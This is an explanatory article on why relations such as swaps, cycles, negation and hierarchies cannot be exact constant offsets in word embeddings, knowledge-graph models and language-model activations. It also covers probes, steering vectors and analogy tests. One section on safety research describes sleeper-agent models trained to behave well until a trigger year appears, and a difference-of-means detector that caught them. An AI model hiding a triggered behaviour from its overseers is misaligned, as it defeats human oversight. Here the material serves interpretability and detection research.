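# Which conceptual relations cannot be represented as constant vector offsets in activations

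## What does it mean for a relation to be a constant offset?

Language models represent words and concepts as vectors, which are lists of numbers. A *relation* is a set of ordered pairs of concepts, such as every country paired with its capital. The simplest geometric form a relation can take is a *constant offset*, a single vector that can be added to the first member of any pair to give the second. For capitals, adding this vector to the vector for "France" gives the vector for "Paris", and adding it to the vector for "Japan" gives the vector for "Tokyo". Some relations come close to this pattern, but others cannot fit it whatever the model learns, which matters to anyone who relies on one vector to detect or change what a model does.

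### Concepts as points

The idea became popular with word embeddings. A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary one vector, often a few hundred numbers long, which a program learns from the contexts the word appears in. Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and words that appear in similar contexts end up close together. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, a program for learning such vectors, and found that the differences between the vectors often carried meaning too.

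An embedding gives "bank" the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money. A modern language model computes new vectors for each text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. A token's *activation* at a given layer is the list of numbers the model holds for that token at that layer. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested two models in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. One of them, Llama-3.1 8B, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

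Each layer adds something to the vector it receives and leaves the old contents in place. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), this is why researchers call the running vector the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write one layer's step as

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP(h′_ℓ)

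Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention block, Attn, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP block then transforms each token's vector separately, starting from h′_ℓ, the sum so far. In the *readout* after the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final activation with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary (it multiplies them entry by entry and sums the products). It converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

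Each layer adds vectors to the activation, but a model doesn't have to relate concepts by adding fixed vectors. Attn and MLP are nonlinear functions of the current activation, so a layer may add one vector when the token is "France" and an unrelated one when it is "Japan". A constant offset is the special case in which the added vector is the same for every member of the relation.

### One vector for every pair

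Write f(a) for the vector that represents concept a. A relation is a constant offset if there is one vector v such that

f(b) = f(a) + v for every pair (a, b) in the relation.

Dai (2020), in *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result*, asked whether every relation between words could be a constant offset, meaning that f(b) − f(a) equals f(d) − f(c) for any two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) in the relation. Dai also required different relations to have different vectors, because otherwise mapping every word to the same point would satisfy the condition.

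In the standard example, with coordinates invented for illustration, "man" is at (1, 2), "woman" at (4, 2), "king" at (1, 6) and "queen" at (4, 6). The first coordinate represents gender and the second represents royal rank. The step from "man" to "woman" is (3, 0), and so is the step from "king" to "queen". Adding (3, 0) to "king" therefore gives "queen". The four points form a parallelogram, so the other two sides also share an offset, (0, 4), which leads from "man" to "king" and from "woman" to "queen".

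Real vectors never line up this neatly. If "queen" were at (4.3, 5.8), the sum would miss it slightly, but the usual analogy test would still count a success as long as no other word were closer. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) defines a different relaxation, which drops the requirement of equal length, so the difference between "easy" and "easiest" need only be parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". A paper reporting that a relation "is an offset" may therefore mean exact equality, a nearest neighbour or a shared direction, and the evidence is nearly always for one of the two weaker claims. How often word embeddings pass even the nearest-neighbour test depends heavily on the relation.

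### Three claims that sound alike

The constant offset is one of several ideas called linear representation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) describe the linear representation hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family of claims" in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Three of these claims matter here. In the table, x is the vector of a single item.

| Claim | What it says | Example |
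|---|---|---|
| A property has a direction | A weighted sum of the entries of x shows whether the item has the property | Whether a statement is true |
| A relation is a constant offset | x + v gives the related item | Man to woman |
| A relation is an affine map | Wx + b gives the related item | Musician to instrument |

The claim about properties is what most researchers mean by the *linear representation hypothesis*. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues held that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong version covers all features and already has counterexamples. The weak version covers only some features, and Lee and colleagues complain that this makes it almost impossible to refute, since a defender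 can always reply that a failing feature was not one of the "some". They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for each claim. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) examined truth, a well-studied feature, by plotting the activations of LLaMA-2 models on simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Within a single topic, the true statements separated clearly from the false ones. A result like that concerns one item at a time and doesn't show how to get from one item to another.

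An *affine map* multiplies a vector by a matrix W, which can stretch, rotate, flip or flatten the space, and then adds a vector b. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for one such map per relation, so that the same W and b would take "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" and "Carol Jantsch" to "tuba". They found one for a good share of relations. A constant offset is the special case in which W leaves every vector unchanged. When they fitted only that case, it reproduced the model's own answers less often than the full map did.

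A property can have a direction even when the matching relation is not a constant offset. Suppose "France" is at (0, 3), "Japan" at (0, 7), "Paris" at (5, 7) and "Tokyo" at (5, 3). The first coordinate separates countries from capitals, so "is a capital" has a direction. But the step from "France" to "Paris" is (5, 4), and the step from "Japan" to "Tokyo" is (5, −4). Their average is (5, 0), and adding that to "France" gives "Tokyo". A constant offset requires the step to be the same in every coordinate, and here it is the same only in the first. The affine map that adds 5 to the first coordinate and replaces the second, y, with 10 − y gets both capitals right.

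The relation itself can also rule out a constant offset. In the royal example, the relation "counterpart of the other gender" contains both (man, woman) and (woman, man). Gender still has a direction, the first coordinate, but the offset (3, 0) that takes "man" to "woman" takes "woman" to (7, 2), where there is no word. Replacing the first coordinate, x, with 5 − x swaps the words in both couples. This is an affine map that no constant offset can reproduce.

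### Estimating the vector

Researchers estimate an offset by taking a sample of pairs, subtracting the first member's vector from the second's in each pair, and averaging the results. Hernandez and colleagues did this with eight examples per relation. Often researchers have only two labelled groups, with no matched pairs. They then usually use the *difference of means*, which is the average activation of the group with the property minus the average activation of the group without it. For example, Marks and Tegmark subtract the mean over false statements from the mean over true ones. When the groups consist of matched pairs, the two methods give the same vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

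Such an average always exists, whether or not the relation is an offset. For the two capitals above, it is an ordinary-looking vector, but adding it to France gives the wrong city. For the gender swap, it is zero because each pair cancels its reverse. To test whether a relation is an offset, we check whether the average works on pairs that were not used to compute it.

### Reading, adding and swapping

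A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts a property from an activation h by computing a weighted sum, w·h + c, and checking whether it exceeds a threshold. Training usually adjusts the weights w until the sums match the labels on a set of examples, though one can also use the difference of means as the weights. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but does not show whether the model uses it to produce its output. Both Barez and colleagues and Lee and colleagues stress this distinction.

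The best vector for detecting a property can differ from the vector that represents it, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to an activation when a text concerns cats and (1, 1) when it is happy. The weights (1, −1) then detect cats perfectly, because they give 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy one. But adding (1, −1) to an activation to make the text more about cats also makes it less happy, because that vector equals two units of "cat" minus one unit of "happy". Probe weights and offsets are both lists of d numbers, but they are different kinds of object because they change differently when the coordinates change. Yao and colleagues explain that if one axis is stretched tenfold, every difference along it grows tenfold, while a probe's weight on that axis has to shrink tenfold to give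 the same answer.

A *steering vector* is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations as it runs, in order to change its behaviour. They typically build it from the differences between positive and negative examples of a concept, then scale it and add it to the activations for any input. Steering applies the offset idea to behaviour by assuming that one displacement works for every input. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, note that results in fact vary by concept and by input. Interventions with a single vector differ in how much they rely on this assumption. In work on how models refuse requests, Andy Arditi and colleagues used one difference of means in two ways. They added it at full length, which treats refusal as a displacement, and they removed each activation's component along it, which depends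 only on the vector's direction. Both worked, but Yao and colleagues observe that the two successes support different claims.

An *interchange intervention* does not require a fixed vector. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines the procedure, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. Researchers run the model on the source and save part of its internal state. They then run it on the base, replace the corresponding part with the saved one, and see how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark took a prompt that ended by asking for a verdict on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Where a swap pushed the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the activation carried information that the verdict depended on. The effect was strongest at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the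 end of the whole prompt. Researchers can also swap only part of an activation by rotating the space, exchanging a few chosen coordinates and rotating back. Because the inserted values can differ with each source, the method can find circles and other shapes that adding a single vector would not reproduce.

### Why safety researchers care

Many tools for checking or controlling models rely on one direction or one added vector. Barez and colleagues describe one that worked well on sleeper agents, models that researchers deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues took the activations for a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference as a detector. Its scores separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an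 AUROC above 99% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect), although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the activations for the two kinds of prompt lay far apart, so that many directions would have separated them. If so, one direction was enough for detection in this case, but the result is weak evidence that one would be enough for properties that a model encodes less conspicuously.

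Truth is harder to represent as a constant offset because statements can be negated. Marks and Tegmark note that an earlier truth probe failed on sentences containing "not". A monitor for lies that fails on such sentences would be of limited use, as would a steering vector that made some answers more honest and others less honest.

### Four kinds of relation

Negation belongs to a class of relations that are hard to represent as constant offsets. Logical negation is an *involution*, a relation that undoes itself when applied twice. "Is married to" is another, since the spouse of one's spouse is oneself. A *cyclic relation* returns to its start after a fixed number of steps: two for an involution, seven for "the next weekday", and twelve for "the next month".

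In a *many-to-one relation*, several first members share one second member. For example, Bach and Beethoven have the same nationality, and many people speak the same language. A *hierarchical relation* links items to broader categories over several levels. A spaniel is a kind of dog, which is a kind of mammal, which is a kind of animal. Hierarchical relations are usually many-to-one as well, since a category such as dog includes both spaniels and poodles.

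Calendars, family ties, nationalities and the word "not" turn up in almost any text. Dai proved that no constant offset can faithfully represent cycles or swaps, however good the training.

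## Which relations does the arithmetic rule out?

Dai's result is one of several limits on constant offsets that take only a line or two of algebra to prove. Researchers worked out most of them for *knowledge graphs*, databases that store facts as triples such as (Paris, located in, France). These databases have large gaps. In Freebase, for example, 71% of people had no recorded place of birth (Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues, *BoxE*, 2020). Programs that fill the gaps learn a vector for each item and then check which missing facts would fit. In 2013 Antoine Bordes and colleagues introduced one such program, TransE, which gives each relation a single vector v and treats the triple (a, relation, b) as true when f(a) + v = f(b). Every relation in TransE is therefore a constant offset by design.

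### What exact offsets cannot represent

Marriage is a swap: it contains both (a, b) and (b, a). An offset for it has to satisfy

f(b) = f(a) + v and f(a) = f(b) + v.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives f(a) = f(a) + 2v, so v = 0 and the two spouses have the same vector. Every other symmetric relation (one that holds in both directions) also gets the vector 0, so this vector can't distinguish "is married to" from "is a neighbour of". *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes how TransE pushes the members of symmetric relations towards each other during training.

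A relation that returns to its starting point after n steps also can't be a nonzero constant offset. Going once around the cycle adds v to the starting vector n times and must give the starting vector back, so nv = 0 and therefore v = 0. If "next day" were a constant offset, all seven weekdays would have the same vector.

In a many-to-one relation, the items that merge are the first members. If Bach and Beethoven both lead to Germany, then f(Bach) + v = f(Beethoven) + v, and the two composers coincide. In a one-to-many relation it is the second members. If Anna speaks French and German, both languages lie at f(Anna) + v, and anyone else who speaks French must speak German too. Some of TransE's successors first multiply each item's vector by a matrix, which lets the two languages have different vectors. The languages still coincide after the multiplication, however, and that is where these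 programs compare them with Anna. Seyed Mehran Kazemi and David Poole proved in 2018 that the false inference about German therefore remains, a result that Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018) restate in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*

"Located in" is *transitive*. Paris is in France and France is in Europe, so Paris is in Europe. If a constant offset v represents this relation, going through France puts Europe at f(Paris) + 2v, while going directly from Paris puts it at f(Paris) + v. *Rot-Pro* (Song, Luo and Huang, 2021) observes that both can hold only if v = 0, which gives all three places the same vector.

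Constant offsets also can't capture the order in which relations are applied, because adding vectors gives the same sum in any order. To find someone's mother's father, we add the vector for "mother" and then the vector for "father", and to find their father's mother, we add the same two vectors in reverse. Both sums give the same point, even though one person is a man and the other is a woman. In *NagE*, Yang, Sha and Hong (2020) use these family relations to argue that a general method must be *non-commutative*, meaning that the order of two steps can matter.

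Rules that can be satisfied separately can also conflict when they must hold together. A parent's mother is a grandparent, and so is a parent's father. With offsets, these rules become parent + mother = grandparent and parent + father = grandparent, so "mother" and "father" must have the same vector. Abboud and colleagues use such conflicts to criticise earlier analyses, which checked one rule at a time.

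Other patterns suit offsets well. If v leads from countries to capitals, −v leads back. Applying a relation with offset v and then one with offset w gives the offset v + w. A relation that never holds in both directions only needs a nonzero v. This is part of why TransE worked as well as it did.

### Dai's theorem

Dai generalized the argument about swaps and cycles. A relation's *order* is the number of times it must be applied to return to the start, which is 2 for antonyms and 24 for the hours of the day. Dai proved that if a set of relations includes one whose order is finite and greater than 1, no assignment of real or complex vectors can represent the set as offsets while giving different relations different vectors.

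Applying one relation after another means adding their vectors, because (f(c) − f(b)) + (f(b) − f(a)) = f(c) − f(a). A relation of order n returns every item to itself after n applications, so its vector v must satisfy nv = f(a) − f(a) = 0, which means v = 0. "One day later", "two days later" and "the same day" would then all have the vector 0 and be indistinguishable.

The proof holds in any number of dimensions, so making the model larger does not remove the limit. It relies on the fact that repeatedly adding a nonzero number to itself never gives zero. This is not true of numbers that wrap around, as the hours on a clock do. *TorusE* (Ebisu and Ichise, 2017) modifies TransE to use such numbers as coordinates, keeping only the fractional part of each, so that 0.9 + 0.2 gives 0.1. An offset of 1/2 then swaps two points, and an offset of 1/7 cycles through seven, like the days of the week.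 The entries of an activation are ordinary numbers, so in a language model the wrapping would have to come from whatever processes the activation afterwards.

Dai also gives an intuition for word2vec, whose offsets approximate ratios between the probabilities of nearby words. Suppose some word is twice as likely to appear near "Tuesday" as near "Monday". If every day's step is the same, the word is four times as likely to appear near "Wednesday" as near "Monday". Seven steps lead back to "Monday", so the word would have to be 128 times as likely to appear near "Monday" as near "Monday", which is impossible.

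Some methods keep only the direction of an offset and ignore its length. Dai argues that the theorem covers these too, which is right as long as every step points the same way, because the steps are then positive multiples of v and cannot add up to zero. Dai says the same of methods that keep only a line, along which steps may point either way. That argument fails for swaps, because the steps from +1 to −1 and back lie on one line, so a line can represent a swap even though a constant offset cannot.

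### When near misses count

Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function*, argued that earlier impossibility proofs for TransE were inaccurate because they required f(a) + v to equal f(b) exactly. In practice, TransE accepts a triple if f(a) + v is within some distance γ of f(b), where γ depends on the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Nayyeri and colleagues re-examined six known limits with such a tolerance and found that five no longer applied.

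The swap was one of the five, but the rescue has a cost. Write d for f(b) − f(a), the step between the spouses. The program accepts the marriage in both directions if |v − d| ≤ γ and |v + d| ≤ γ. Squaring and adding these gives

|v|² + |d|² ≤ γ².

With a v of length 3 and a tolerance of 5, the spouses can be up to 4 apart. But f(a) + v is only 3 away from f(a), so the program also accepts that a is married to a. This is unavoidable because, by the inequality, any tolerance wide enough for the swap is at least as long as v. In their supplementary proof, Nayyeri and colleagues describe the relation that TransE can represent as symmetric and *reflexive*, which means that it holds between every item and itself.

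The remaining limit is that TransE cannot represent a relation such as "admires" if some people admire themselves and others do not. TransE scores whether a admires b by the distance from f(a) + v to f(b). When a and b are the same person, that distance is the length of v, whoever the person is, so TransE must classify either everyone or no one as admiring themselves.

A language model's readout works differently, because it ranks the possible answers instead of accepting everything within reach. Suppose it gives each token a score that is linear in the activation, and let u_a and u_b be the stored vectors for the answers a and b. Let h_a and h_b be the activations for the same two items before anyone adds v. For the offset to swap them, b must outscore a when we start from a, and a must outscore b when we start from b:

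(u_b − u_a)·(h_a + v) > 0

(u_a − u_b)·(h_b + v) > 0

Adding the two lines, the terms with v cancel, which leaves

(u_b − u_a)·(h_a − h_b) > 0.

This condition depends only on the readout, not on v, and any readout that recognises both items correctly violates it. Correct recognition means that a outscores b on h_a and b outscores a on h_b. Adding those two inequalities gives the same expression with "< 0", so no vector can perform the swap.

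Longer cycles behave in the same way. In each step the next item has to outscore the current one. Over the whole cycle every u appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so v drops out of the sum. Constants added to the scores drop out too, which means that the proof also covers *nearest-neighbour decoding*, where the answer is the item whose vector lies closest. (The closest point p to h is the one with the highest p·h − |p|²/2, a linear score with a constant.)

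The result is weaker than the exact one, because it shows only that at least one step in each cycle must fail. For swaps, an offset can work in at most one direction per couple, so it gets at most half of the ordered pairs right. For weekdays, it gets at most six out of seven right. A model can achieve this by placing Monday to Sunday at 1 to 7 on a line and adding 1, which fails only on Sunday. For months, the maximum is eleven out of twelve. An offset can therefore score highly on a cyclic relation, so the informative test is whether the step from the last item back to the first works.

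A swap can still succeed in two ways despite the proof. First, the readout can perform the swap itself. If a model's scoring vectors for "man" and "woman" were exchanged, it would output "woman" for the "man" activation without any offset. Second, and more realistically, someone may add v at an early layer. The later layers then act as part of the readout, and because they are nonlinear, they can treat the shifted activation in ways that no linear score could. The proof applies in full to a vector added just before the final scoring. For a vector added earlier, it shows that any successful swap depends on the later layers.

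The other way around the problem is to forbid the starting item as an answer. Word analogy tests normally do this, and according to *Sentence Analogies* (2020), it raises scores drastically and may bias them. Under this rule, even v = 0 can succeed for a swap. If "man" and "woman" are each other's nearest neighbours, each is the best remaining answer for the other. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, warns that when the offset is small, the test may simply return a neighbour of the starting word.

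With nearest-neighbour decoding, one fixed vector v cannot take every item in a cycle of three or more steps to the next, even if the starting item is excluded from the candidates. For weekdays, adding v to each day must give a point closer to the next day than to the previous one. When we add up these inequalities for all seven days, v cancels again. Everything else cancels too, because the closeness of each pair of adjacent days counts once in favour and once against. This leaves 0 > 0, which is a contradiction.

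Many-to-one relations are no longer ruled out. Suppose Germany is at (10, 0), Austria is at (10, 6), and the offset v is (10, 0). If Bach is at (0, 1), Beethoven at (0, −1) and Schubert at (0, 5), adding v moves them to (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 5). Germany is the nearest country to the first two points and Austria to the third, so all three answers are right even though no two composers share a vector. The offset only has to move each composer into the region of points that decode to the right country. This works only if the composers' vectors already encode nationality, because adding the same vector to all of them adds no information about any one of them.

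A tolerance also lets a constant offset represent short transitive chains. If Paris, France and Europe are at 0, 1 and 2, with an offset of 1.5 and a tolerance of 0.5, the program accepts any step between 1 and 2. That includes the step from Paris to Europe, but not the step from France to Paris or from Paris to itself. No readout, however, can recover the order in which vectors were added, because adding "mother" and "father" in either order produces the same point.

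### Seven weekdays on a circle

Researchers have found the days of the week arranged in circles inside language models. If the days sit at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each day about 51.4 degrees after the last, the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). The other steps have the same length but point in different directions. The seven steps form a closed loop, so they add up to zero, and averaging them to estimate the offset gives the zero vector.

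Using Monday's step for every day gives these results:

| Start | Position | After adding Monday's step | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.62, 0.78) | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (0.25, 1.56) | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.60, 1.76) | Wednesday |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−1.28, 1.22) | Thursday |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | (−1.28, 0.35) | Thursday |
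| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | (−0.60, −0.19) | Friday |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | (0.25, 0.00) | Monday |

Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to each day gives the correct next day for three of the seven. The same vector moves Friday and Saturday backward because they are on the far side of the circle. Friday ends up 0.39 from Thursday and 1.69 from Saturday, the correct answer. Excluding the starting day from the possible answers corrects the result for Wednesday, but not for Thursday, Friday or Saturday.

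The circle reflects the structure of the week better than the line does, but a constant offset gets fewer days right on the circle than the six out of seven it gets on the line. Rotating every point by a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees, takes each day exactly to the next, including Sunday to Monday.

### Setting a value and toggling it

Suppose a model stores truth in one coordinate, with +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the readout checks the sign. Negation has to take +1 to −1, a step of −2, and −1 to +1, a step of +2. An offset of −2 correctly moves a true statement to −1, but it moves a false statement to −3, which is still false. A longer vector only moves both further in the same direction.

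A fixed vector can therefore *set* the value but not *toggle* it, because toggling requires a different step depending on the current value. Setting the value to "false" is a many-to-one relation, since both true and false lead to false, so it needs only a tolerant readout. A tolerant readout doesn't help with toggling, because toggling swaps the two values.

The difference of means between true and false statements is +2 here, and adding it makes every statement register as true. This is good evidence that truth has a direction, but it doesn't show that the model negates statements by adding a vector. Negation is also difficult for probes, for a separate reason. A statement's truth can depend on the product of two signs, and no weighted sum of those signs reproduces their product.

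To toggle the value, a model can multiply it by −1. In a space with many dimensions, the matching operation is a *reflection*, which reverses the component along the truth direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If n is a vector of length 1 in that direction and m is the midpoint between true and false, the reflection takes x to

x − 2(n·x − m)n.

This is an affine map, and applying it twice restores x. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists reflections and general affine maps among the methods for editing activations, but names adding a vector as the most popular. A network can also toggle the value by adding −2 or +2 depending on its current value, but this offset is not constant.

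### Rotations, reflections, projections and regions

Sun and colleagues' RotatE replaces TransE's addition with rotation. It represents each item as a list of complex numbers, which are points in a plane, and each relation turns each of these points about the origin by a set angle. Rotating a complex number means multiplying it by some r of length 1. A swap now requires r² = 1, so r is either 1, which leaves every point where it is, or −1, a half-turn that exchanges two opposite points without merging them. A cycle of n steps needs an angle of 360/n degrees. Reversing a relation turns the points by the same angle the other way, and applying relations in sequence adds their angles.

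Benchmark results are consistent with this. In WN18RR, a set of facts about English words, one symmetric relation, "derivationally related form", accounts for about 34.5% of the facts. In the results that Abboud and colleagues compile, RotatE has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.476 on WN18RR, compared with 0.223 for TransE. (This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so always ranking it second would give 0.5.) But RotatE puts the correct answer in the top ten only slightly more often, 57.1% of the time compared with 52.9%. This would be expected if TransE places symmetric partners near each other but cannot rank the right one first. The comparison doesn't isolate symmetry, because the programs differ on other patterns too. On a benchmark drawn from Freebase, their mean reciprocal ranks were nearly equal, at 0.338 for RotatE and 0.332 for TransE.

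Rotation also has limits. Song and colleagues show that a transitive relation forces every angle to be a whole number of full turns, which again leaves all the items in a chain at one point. Many-to-one relations also fail under an exact test, since a rotation never brings two different points together. Abboud and colleagues found that rotation can also force an asymmetric relation to be symmetric. Suppose a cousin's child is a relative, and "cousin" and "relative" are both symmetric. Those two relations then have only angles of 0 or 180 degrees, so "has child" must too. That makes "has child" symmetric, which would mean every child is its parent's parent.

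Rotations of a plane also commute, so turning by 30 degrees and then by 50 is the same as turning by 50 and then by 30. *Relation Embedding with Dihedral Group in Knowledge Graph* (2019) adds reflections so that order can matter. A quarter-turn followed by a reflection in the horizontal axis takes the point (1, 0) to (0, −1), but the same operations in the opposite order take it to (0, 1). Yang and colleagues use rotations in three dimensions, which do not generally commute either. *Block-Diagonal Orthogonal Relation and Matrix Entity for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhu and Shimodaira, 2024) allows any orthogonal matrix, which covers rotations and reflections in every dimension. Dai mentions the general solution of using invertible matrices, which can represent every relation that has the structure of a group, meaning roughly that one can always combine and undo the steps. For example, we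 can give each weekday its own coordinate and use a matrix that moves each coordinate's value to the next.

The family relations don't quite have that structure. Siblings share a mother, so "mother of" has no unique reverse, and an invertible matrix that took each child exactly to its mother would have to give the siblings the same vector. Sending several children to one mother calls for a *projection*, which discards some directions and keeps others. For example, projecting people onto the coordinates that record nationality sends Bach and Beethoven to the same point but leaves their original vectors distinct. Projecting a second time changes nothing, and Song and colleagues use this property for transitive relations. Their program, Rot-Pro, projects both items before comparing them, so Paris, France and Europe can differ as long as their projections agree. But if the projections agree exactly,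 France also counts as located in Paris, so the direction of the relation has to come from approximate scores.

BoxE, by Abboud and colleagues, represents each relation as two regions, or boxes, one for first members and one for second members. Each item has a point and a second vector, called its "bump". The triple (a, relation, b) is true if a's point shifted by b's bump falls inside the first box and b's point shifted by a's bump falls inside the second. If the two boxes are identical, the relation is symmetric. If one relation's boxes lie inside another's, the first relation implies the second, as "is the capital of" implies "is located in". With exact offsets, such an implication would give both relations the same vector, so every city would be a capital.

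Abboud and colleagues proved that BoxE can represent any set of true and false triples if it has as many dimensions as the number of items times the number of relations. The proof begins with a model in which every triple is true and makes them false one at a time. Each time it pushes an item out of a box along a coordinate reserved for that item and relation, and adjusts the other vectors and boxes so that no other triple changes. For 1,000 items and 10 relations, this takes 10,000 dimensions. As Abboud and colleagues acknowledge, a model with this ability may merely memorise its facts, so they also compared which rules the programs can represent in general:

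| Rule | TransE | RotatE | BoxE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: (a, b) implies (b, a) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inversion: one relation is the reverse of another | One rule at a time | Yes | Yes |
| Implication: one relation implies another | No | No | Yes |
| Composition: two relations in sequence give a third | One rule at a time | One rule at a time | No |

BoxE gains implication and symmetry but loses composition, the one thing that addition does naturally. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, found a related conflict between negation and composition when models learn new facts through small changes to their weights. They represent each fact by its gradient, a vector showing how the fact's score responds to small weight changes. The gradients of a fact and its negation must be exact opposites if every change that raises one score is to lower the other equally, so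 negation has to act as a sign flip. But in Qwen3 and Olmo3 models, Chang and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.85 between the two gradients, where exact opposites would give −1. Training such a model on a fact will therefore tend to raise the score of its negation as well.

Even perfect sign flips would not solve composition. Chang and colleagues show that composition requires combining two facts with "and", and that on linear features this takes a bilinear function B, which is linear in each of its two inputs. Joining a fact to itself with "and" gives the same fact, so B(x, x) = x, and for its negation B(−x, −x) = −x. But the two minus signs cancel in a bilinear function, so B(−x, −x) = B(x, x) = x. So x = −x, which is true only when x = 0, as with the married couple. The result applies only to guarantees that hold for every small change to the weights. Chang and colleagues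 allow that a carefully chosen change, or nonlinear effects, could still carry a new fact through to its consequences.

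## What did word embeddings show?

Psychologists tried constant offsets on analogies forty years before word2vec. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) traces the idea to 1973, when David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson found that completing a parallelogram worked well for solving analogies among a small set of animal words. The idea had little influence until programs could learn vectors for a whole vocabulary.

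### The analogy test

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, tested their vectors with questions such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" Call the example pair a and a′, the third word b and the correct answer b′. The program answers with the word closest to

b + (a′ − a).

Closeness here means *cosine similarity*, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

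The test covered 14 relations, with 8,869 questions about facts and meanings and 10,675 about grammar. Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs by hand and combined them into questions, so 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500. Only the exact word counted as correct, so synonyms were marked wrong. The best vectors got 65.6% right. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one added about 10 points, which suggests that a single pair's offset contains a lot besides the relation.

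Capitals and their countries made up 57% of the questions about facts and meanings, so a high score could come largely from one relation. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 99,200 questions on 40 relations, ten in each of four groups. The groups are inflection, which changes a word's grammatical form; derivation, which makes a new word from it; encyclopedic facts; and lexical relations, such as synonyms, antonyms and *hypernyms* (broader categories, as "fruit" is for "plum").

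Vectors from GloVe, a program similar to word2vec, answered 80.4% of the older questions but only 28.5% of the new ones. A second set of vectors, which Gladkova and colleagues made by compressing counts of which words occur together, averaged 22.1%. Its results varied enormously within each group:

| Group | Easiest relation | Hardest relation |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student, students (71%) | following, follows (20%) |
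| Derivation | create, recreate (24%) | life, lifeless (0%) |
| Encyclopedic facts | Athens, Greece (77%) | fox, den (0%) |
| Lexical relations | up, down (33%) | player, team (0%) |

Hypernyms scored only 10% for animals and 4% for other things, even though BATS accepts several answers (both "mammal" and "canine" are right for "dog"). Oddly, antonyms like "up, down" were the easiest lexical relation, although they are swaps (each word maps to the other), which no nonzero offset can represent exactly.

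### Right answers without a shared offset

Mikolov and colleagues excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen allowed them in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the answer was b, the starting word, 93% of the time and a′ another 5%.

Linzen also tried leaving the offset out. With the question words excluded again, choosing the nearest neighbour of b got 70% of plurals right, because "bananas" is already close to "banana". Subtracting the offset from b instead of adding it still got 45%. Across all the relations, the offset method scored about 60% and the nearest neighbour about 24%, so the offset contributed, but much less than the headline score implies.

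Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explain why. Write o_a for the example's offset, a′ − a, and o_b for the correct one, b′ − b. Apart from the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is

(b + o_a)·b′ = b·b′ + o_a·o_b + o_a·b.

Only the middle term measures whether the two offsets agree. The first measures how similar b and b′ are, and the last does not depend on b′. In word2vec vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that the first term was the largest and the middle term was almost always smaller.

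The same algebra shows how well the offsets must agree if b is allowed as an answer. Suppose every word vector has length 1. For b′ to beat b, the dot product of b + o_a with b′ − b must be positive, which works out as

o_a·o_b > 1 − b·b′ = |o_b|²/2.

If two offsets are equally long, adding one to the starting word gives a point closer to the correct word than to the starting word only when the offsets' cosine similarity exceeds 0.5. The average in word2vec is below 0.3 even for inflection. Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so the result lands closer to the starting word because the offsets point in different directions, not because they are too short.

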